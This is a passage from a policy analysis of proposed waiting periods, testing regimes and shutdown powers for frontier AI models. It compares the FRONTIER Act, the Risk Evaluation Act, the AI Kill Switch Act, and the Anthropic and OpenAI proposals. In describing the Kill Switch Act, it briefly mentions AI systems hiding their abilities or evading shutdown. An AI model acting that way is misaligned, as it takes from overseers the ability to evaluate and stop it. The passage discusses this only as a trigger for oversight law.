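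The US rules for new chemicals used to work in a similar way. A manufacturer notified the Environmental Protection Agency and could start production after 90 days if the agency hadn't acted. Since Congress changed the law in 2016, the agency has had to make a finding about the chemical's risk before production begins. If the agency is late, it normally has to refund the company's fee, but the company still has to wait for the finding.

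| System | First wait | If officials say nothing | More time | Early clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mergers | Usually 30 days | The companies can close the deal | Request for information, then 30 days after the companies comply | The agencies can end the wait early |
| Drug trials | 30 days | The trial can begin | Clinical hold until the agency lifts it | The agency can allow an earlier start |
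| New chemicals | 90 days | The company has to keep waiting | Up to 90 more days for good cause, or a pause at the company's request | Production can begin once the agency makes a favourable finding |

In mergers, companies can also voluntarily give officials more time. A buyer can withdraw its notice and file it again within two business days, which restarts the 30-day waiting period without another fee. Companies do this to avoid a long information request. An AI developer might prefer to do the same if testers were close to finishing, particularly if the alternative was an order.

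If the antitrust agencies let the waiting period expire without objecting to a merger, they can still sue after the companies have closed the deal. The drug agency can also halt a trial that has already begun. An AI law could give the government a similar power over hosted models, which developers can withdraw, but an order issued after release would achieve little for open weights.

This difference suggests two defaults. A developer could be allowed to release a hosted model if the agency hadn't objected by the end of the waiting period, so that an understaffed agency couldn't keep a product off the market by falling behind. For open weights above a danger threshold, the law could require a finding before release. The open-weight rule would be more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge, so it would need a firm deadline for the finding and a quick way to go to court if officials missed it.

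Officials would also need some power to pause the waiting period, since a developer could otherwise give testers a login that doesn't work on day 1 and a working model only on day 25. But if any question from a tester pauses the period, 30 days can become 100. A sensible rule would pause it only while the developer had yet to provide something on a published list, such as the final version of the model or the developer's own test results. An extension for any other reason should require a written finding and have a fixed maximum length.

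Early clearance would remove much of the delay for harmless models. If an upgrade passes the tests in eight days, there is no reason to hold it back for another 22. But the merger agencies suspended routine early clearance from February 2021 until February 2025, so a developer couldn't safely plan a launch around early clearance that was left to officials' discretion. A right to clearance after passing a set list of tests would be more useful.

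### A licence without a pass mark

The bill closest to a pre-release barrier is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to join an Energy Department testing programme and hand over material on request, possibly including the weights, code and training data. Nobody could deploy a covered model without meeting these duties, and the ban expressly covers open-source releases. Violations would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

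The bill doesn't say how long the tests should last, what results a model needs to pass, or how a developer can appeal. It's also unclear what a developer must do to count as taking part. If enrolling and answering requests is enough, a developer could release a model the day after enrolling, whatever the tests later found. If the developer has to wait for the department to finish testing, the department could keep the model off the market indefinitely by never finishing.

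The bill gives the department no express power to reject a model, so even a terrible report might not stop a release. The programme's main purpose is to gather evidence for Congress. The department would have to recommend a system of permanent oversight within 360 days of the bill becoming law. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

Some of the evidence would be hard to gather in any release window. The tests are supposed to estimate the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which include damage to civil liberties, economic competition and labour markets. Although a few weeks of laboratory testing can show whether a model is able to hack a hospital, it can't show how the model will affect wages.

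### An emergency order with an expiry date

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, has no waiting period. It would instead let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", including by stopping its development or internal use. The bill defines catastrophic risk much as California does.

The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes two kinds of order. A provisional order needs a preliminary determination and expires after 45 days. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too imminent. A final order needs a written finding and expires after 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding. Each order must state what the developer has to do to get it lifted.

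Suppose the Secretary issues a provisional order on 25 March 2027, six days before Halden's planned launch. Halden has until 4 April to ask for a hearing. If it asks on the last day, the Secretary has until 4 May to decide, and the order expires on 9 May. A final order issued on 9 May could keep the model off the market until 7 August. Together, the two orders would last 135 days, far longer than any release window under discussion.

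Halden would have better protection than Anthropic had in June. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to disclose the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supported it. After a final order, Halden could sue in the federal district court in Washington, which would have to set a schedule within ten days.

But no court could review the provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except on a claim that the law itself violates the Constitution. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse without a final order, Halden could lose 45 days, nearly the whole median lead in Epoch's data, without a court ruling on whether the evidence was good enough. The hearing wouldn't fully solve this, since the Secretary can appoint the hearing officer.

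The bill would also bar federal officials, including the president, from using another law to hold back a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, unless that law specifically referred to the bill. A developer could challenge such an action in court. This might have ruled out the June directive if the government had justified it on that ground. Commerce could still argue that an export letter was about foreign intelligence services rather than a catastrophe.

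An emergency power only works before launch if somebody tells the Secretary about the danger. The public transparency report the bill requires isn't due until deployment, which is too late. The best early source would be an "independent verification organization", a licensed private body that would continuously assess each of the largest developers. It would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The requirement to have an assessor covers companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, so a smaller developer could launch without one.

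Employees could fill part of that gap, but *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out that the bill has no whistleblower protections, although an earlier draft from the same sponsors had them. The bill does create a confidential channel for incident reports. It would also override parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws, including reporting rules.

### A kill switch for models already in use

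The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is mainly about what happens after release. It would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow down, suspend or shut off their most powerful systems. According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence.

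Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* reports fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency shutdown order, and describes such an order as a response to catastrophic harm caused by a deployed model. According to FindLaw, an order could follow ten or more deaths or more than $100 million in damage, but also a finding that a system was hiding its abilities or evading shutdown.

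The power might sometimes be useful before launch, since testers could in principle discover hidden abilities by then. Deaths and damage would come too late to inform a release decision. A shutdown order also couldn't stop people from using copies of an open-weight model that they had already downloaded.

### What the companies propose

Anthropic's June 2026 proposal would require testing of models above a computing threshold. Amodei's outline lists four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A government agency or a licensed private organisation would run the tests, and the government could block or reverse a release that posed an unacceptable risk.

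He compares this to aviation safety. The comparison fits the power to keep an unsafe product out of use, but not the timing, because his outline sets no number of days for testing and doesn't say what happens if the tests run late. He also calls for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, but doesn't name a court or appeal body.

OpenAI proposed a much weaker role for government in the same month. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, covers the company's blueprint. CAISI would test models before release but could not block them, even if the results were alarming. A developer could also go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. This resembles the rule for drug trials, but without the clinical hold.

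According to *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), from the progressive news site Common Dreams, OpenAI and its rivals had not closed this gap by late autumn. The article described Amodei's November proposal as more detailed than those from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI, with more explicit limits.

| Proposal | Trigger | Days | Who decides | If officials do nothing | Appeal or other check |
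|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Evaluation Act | More than 10^26 operations | None set | Energy Department tests, with no express power to reject | Unclear | None in the bill |
| Frontier Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | No wait; orders of 45 and 90 days | Commerce Secretary | Release goes ahead | Hearing, then federal court after a final order |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Catastrophic harm, hidden abilities or evading shutdown | No wait; shutdown by order | Secretary of Homeland Security | Model stays in use | Must consult two other officials |
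| Anthropic, June | Computing threshold, then unacceptable risk | None in the outline | Government, using outside tests | Not specified | Protection against arbitrary decisions |
| OpenAI, June | The most capable models | A deadline for CAISI | Developer | Release goes ahead | CAISI cannot block |

None of these proposals combines a fixed wait, a decision-maker who can block a release, a clear default and an appeal. The Frontier Act has the best procedure, but it relies on officials hearing about the danger in time. Adding a 30-day wait would solve much of that problem, and if testers found a danger on day 25, the Act's provisional order could keep the release on hold after the wait ended.

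### Amodei's 60 to 90 days

Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) that stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable" but that companies need to slow down enough to develop AI safely. Two of his five principles for legislation are easy to confuse.

Under one proposal, government agencies or organisations they license would test frontier models, and the government could block a public release, a training run or a company's internal use of a model. Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" for these decisions. Neither Stanton's account nor Hot Air's gives a number of days for this blocking power.

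The other is a speed limit on AI that helps build its own successors. A new model with significantly greater abilities could not help improve future frontier models for "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", according to the proposal as quoted by Hot Air. An agency could lengthen the period considerably, and safety work would probably be exempt.

The 60 to 90 days therefore restrict when a developer can use a model to build the next one, not when it can release the model. If Halden finished training on 1 March and the wait ran from that date, it could sell the model to the public on 31 March but could not use it to build the next one until 30 April with a 60-day wait, or 30 May with a 90-day wait. The rule would also need to cover other developers, since a rival could otherwise buy access to Halden's model and use it for its own research.

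Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter waiting period. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on more capable models. Amodei calls the wait experimental, and it is less than a quarter of the shortest one he wants Congress to impose.

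A good reason to limit internal use separately is that a release window does not restrict the research AI does inside the company. Freedom Bunker reports that METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, found Anthropic improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR estimated that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI doing research.

The two powers could still work together. Testers could use the research wait to study a model before its developer came to depend on it, and officials might learn about problems well before launch. But the testers would need access from the end of training, which the research wait alone would not give them.

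### Who would control the regulator?

Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals had "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Some critics think Anthropic would control the regulator, and others think the regulator would have too much power over companies.

Hot Air makes the first argument, claiming that Anthropic and its associates built or funded most of the organisations able to evaluate frontier models, so mandatory outside testing would put Anthropic's friends in charge of its competitors. The article offers little evidence that particular evaluators have been biased, and some of its claims about their personal lives are irrelevant to the quality of their work. But few people can test these models, and many of them have worked for a developer or hope to.

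The Frontier Act contains some protection against this. An organisation would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry to get a licence, and it would have to report its sources of funding. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would review the market's independence every year. These rules would reveal financial ties more easily than friendships or hopes of a future job. Government testers with secure funding would avoid some of the problem, though they too can move to industry.

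Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, worries more about the officials. According to Freedom Bunker, he complains that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but says nothing about controlling the people who could switch it off. The complaint goes too far, since Amodei asks for a defined process to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions. But he leaves the details open, and the unexplained order in June did a lot of damage in three weeks. A law that only adds a power to block would increase the risk of such orders. Published criteria, a burden of proof on the government and an automatic expiry date would all make abuse harder.

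A waiting period is less open to favouritism than a power to block, because it applies to every covered model for the same number of days. Officials would have discretion mostly over extensions and early clearance, which a president could use to help one company and hurt another. A law should therefore require officials to publish their reasons for both, at least after the launch.

Le Pogam also argues that large companies can afford lawyers and will write rules that keep others out. Waiting is indeed harder on a small developer that has only one product and little cash. Amodei replies that the regulation he supports falls "entirely or disproportionately" on frontier companies. Hot Air disputes this, reporting that sample legislation Anthropic circulated in Congress covers models trained with 10^25 operations, about a hundredth of what today's leading models use. If the report is right, the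 threshold would cover models well behind the frontier, and some of their developers would have to wait for tests of abilities that older models already have.

Raising the threshold would help, but exempting small companies altogether would create a gap, because a new company could release a dangerous model before earning much revenue. A better approach is to base the wait on the model's computing power or abilities and to give small developers free testing and fast clearance.

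Outsiders would also have to check that companies obeyed the rules. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm when it planned to start training its next model, or whether it keeps new models away from research for 14 days. Checking is a much bigger problem for a wait before research use than for a wait before release, because everyone can see when a model goes on sale.

Even honest tests may change little. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that the main laboratories already test their models and use outside testers, and asks what would give the results force. He thinks a reluctant company could produce a risk report that met the letter of the law but hid the important parts. Both points support giving an official the power to act on test results, because if the report is ignored, the waiting period only delays the release.

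Other critics think a waiting period is far too weak. Representative Greg Casar wrote in a post quoted by Common Dreams that Congress "must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to do so. Waiting 30 or 90 days would not make an uncontrollable model safe. A waiting period with a power to block release could keep such a model off the market, but it would not stop the company from building it.

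### The Accord, the Force and the new Congress

The White House has not proposed a binding waiting period. The companies that signed its accord in September accepted voluntary principles that Trump called "morally binding", according to MeriTalk (2026). The accord does not give any official the power to hold back a model. Amodei welcomed it for supporting the use of outside evaluators within companies.

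On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate AI policy and recommend how to oversee the technology. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. It has 120 days to report to the president, so its recommendations are due by 1 February 2027.

Clayton's comments suggest that the report will focus on incidents. He wants companies to tell the government promptly when their systems cause harm, and is considering making this mandatory. One of his examples was 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's AI agents submitted to the State Department during testing. He also said the government should stay informed while "not holding people back from making these developments", so he doesn't seem to be preparing a waiting period.

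Congress may be more willing. The FRONTIER Act is pending in House committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), and it will lapse with the other two bills when the current Congress ends in early January. Sponsors can reintroduce all three in the next Congress, when Democrats will control both chambers.

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, puts the Democrats at 56 of 100 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House. They would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require, and 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 40 in the House to override a presidential veto. Wiblin expects Trump to oppose binding regulation and doubts that Congress would have enough votes to override him on strict rules for the pace of development.

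He sees better prospects for whistleblower protections, mandatory incident reports and kill switches. These would help officials respond to problems but would not guarantee them time with a model before its release. Steven Cohen, a professor at Columbia University, told Newsweek that the administration would veto any regulation Congress passed. But Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans have seen the results of inaction and may cooperate.

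Congress could also attach AI measures to the annual defence bill, which is harder for a president to veto. Wiblin's first choice is proper funding for CAISSI (formerly CAISI). This would pay for the testers whose work takes up most of a waiting period, though it would not create one.
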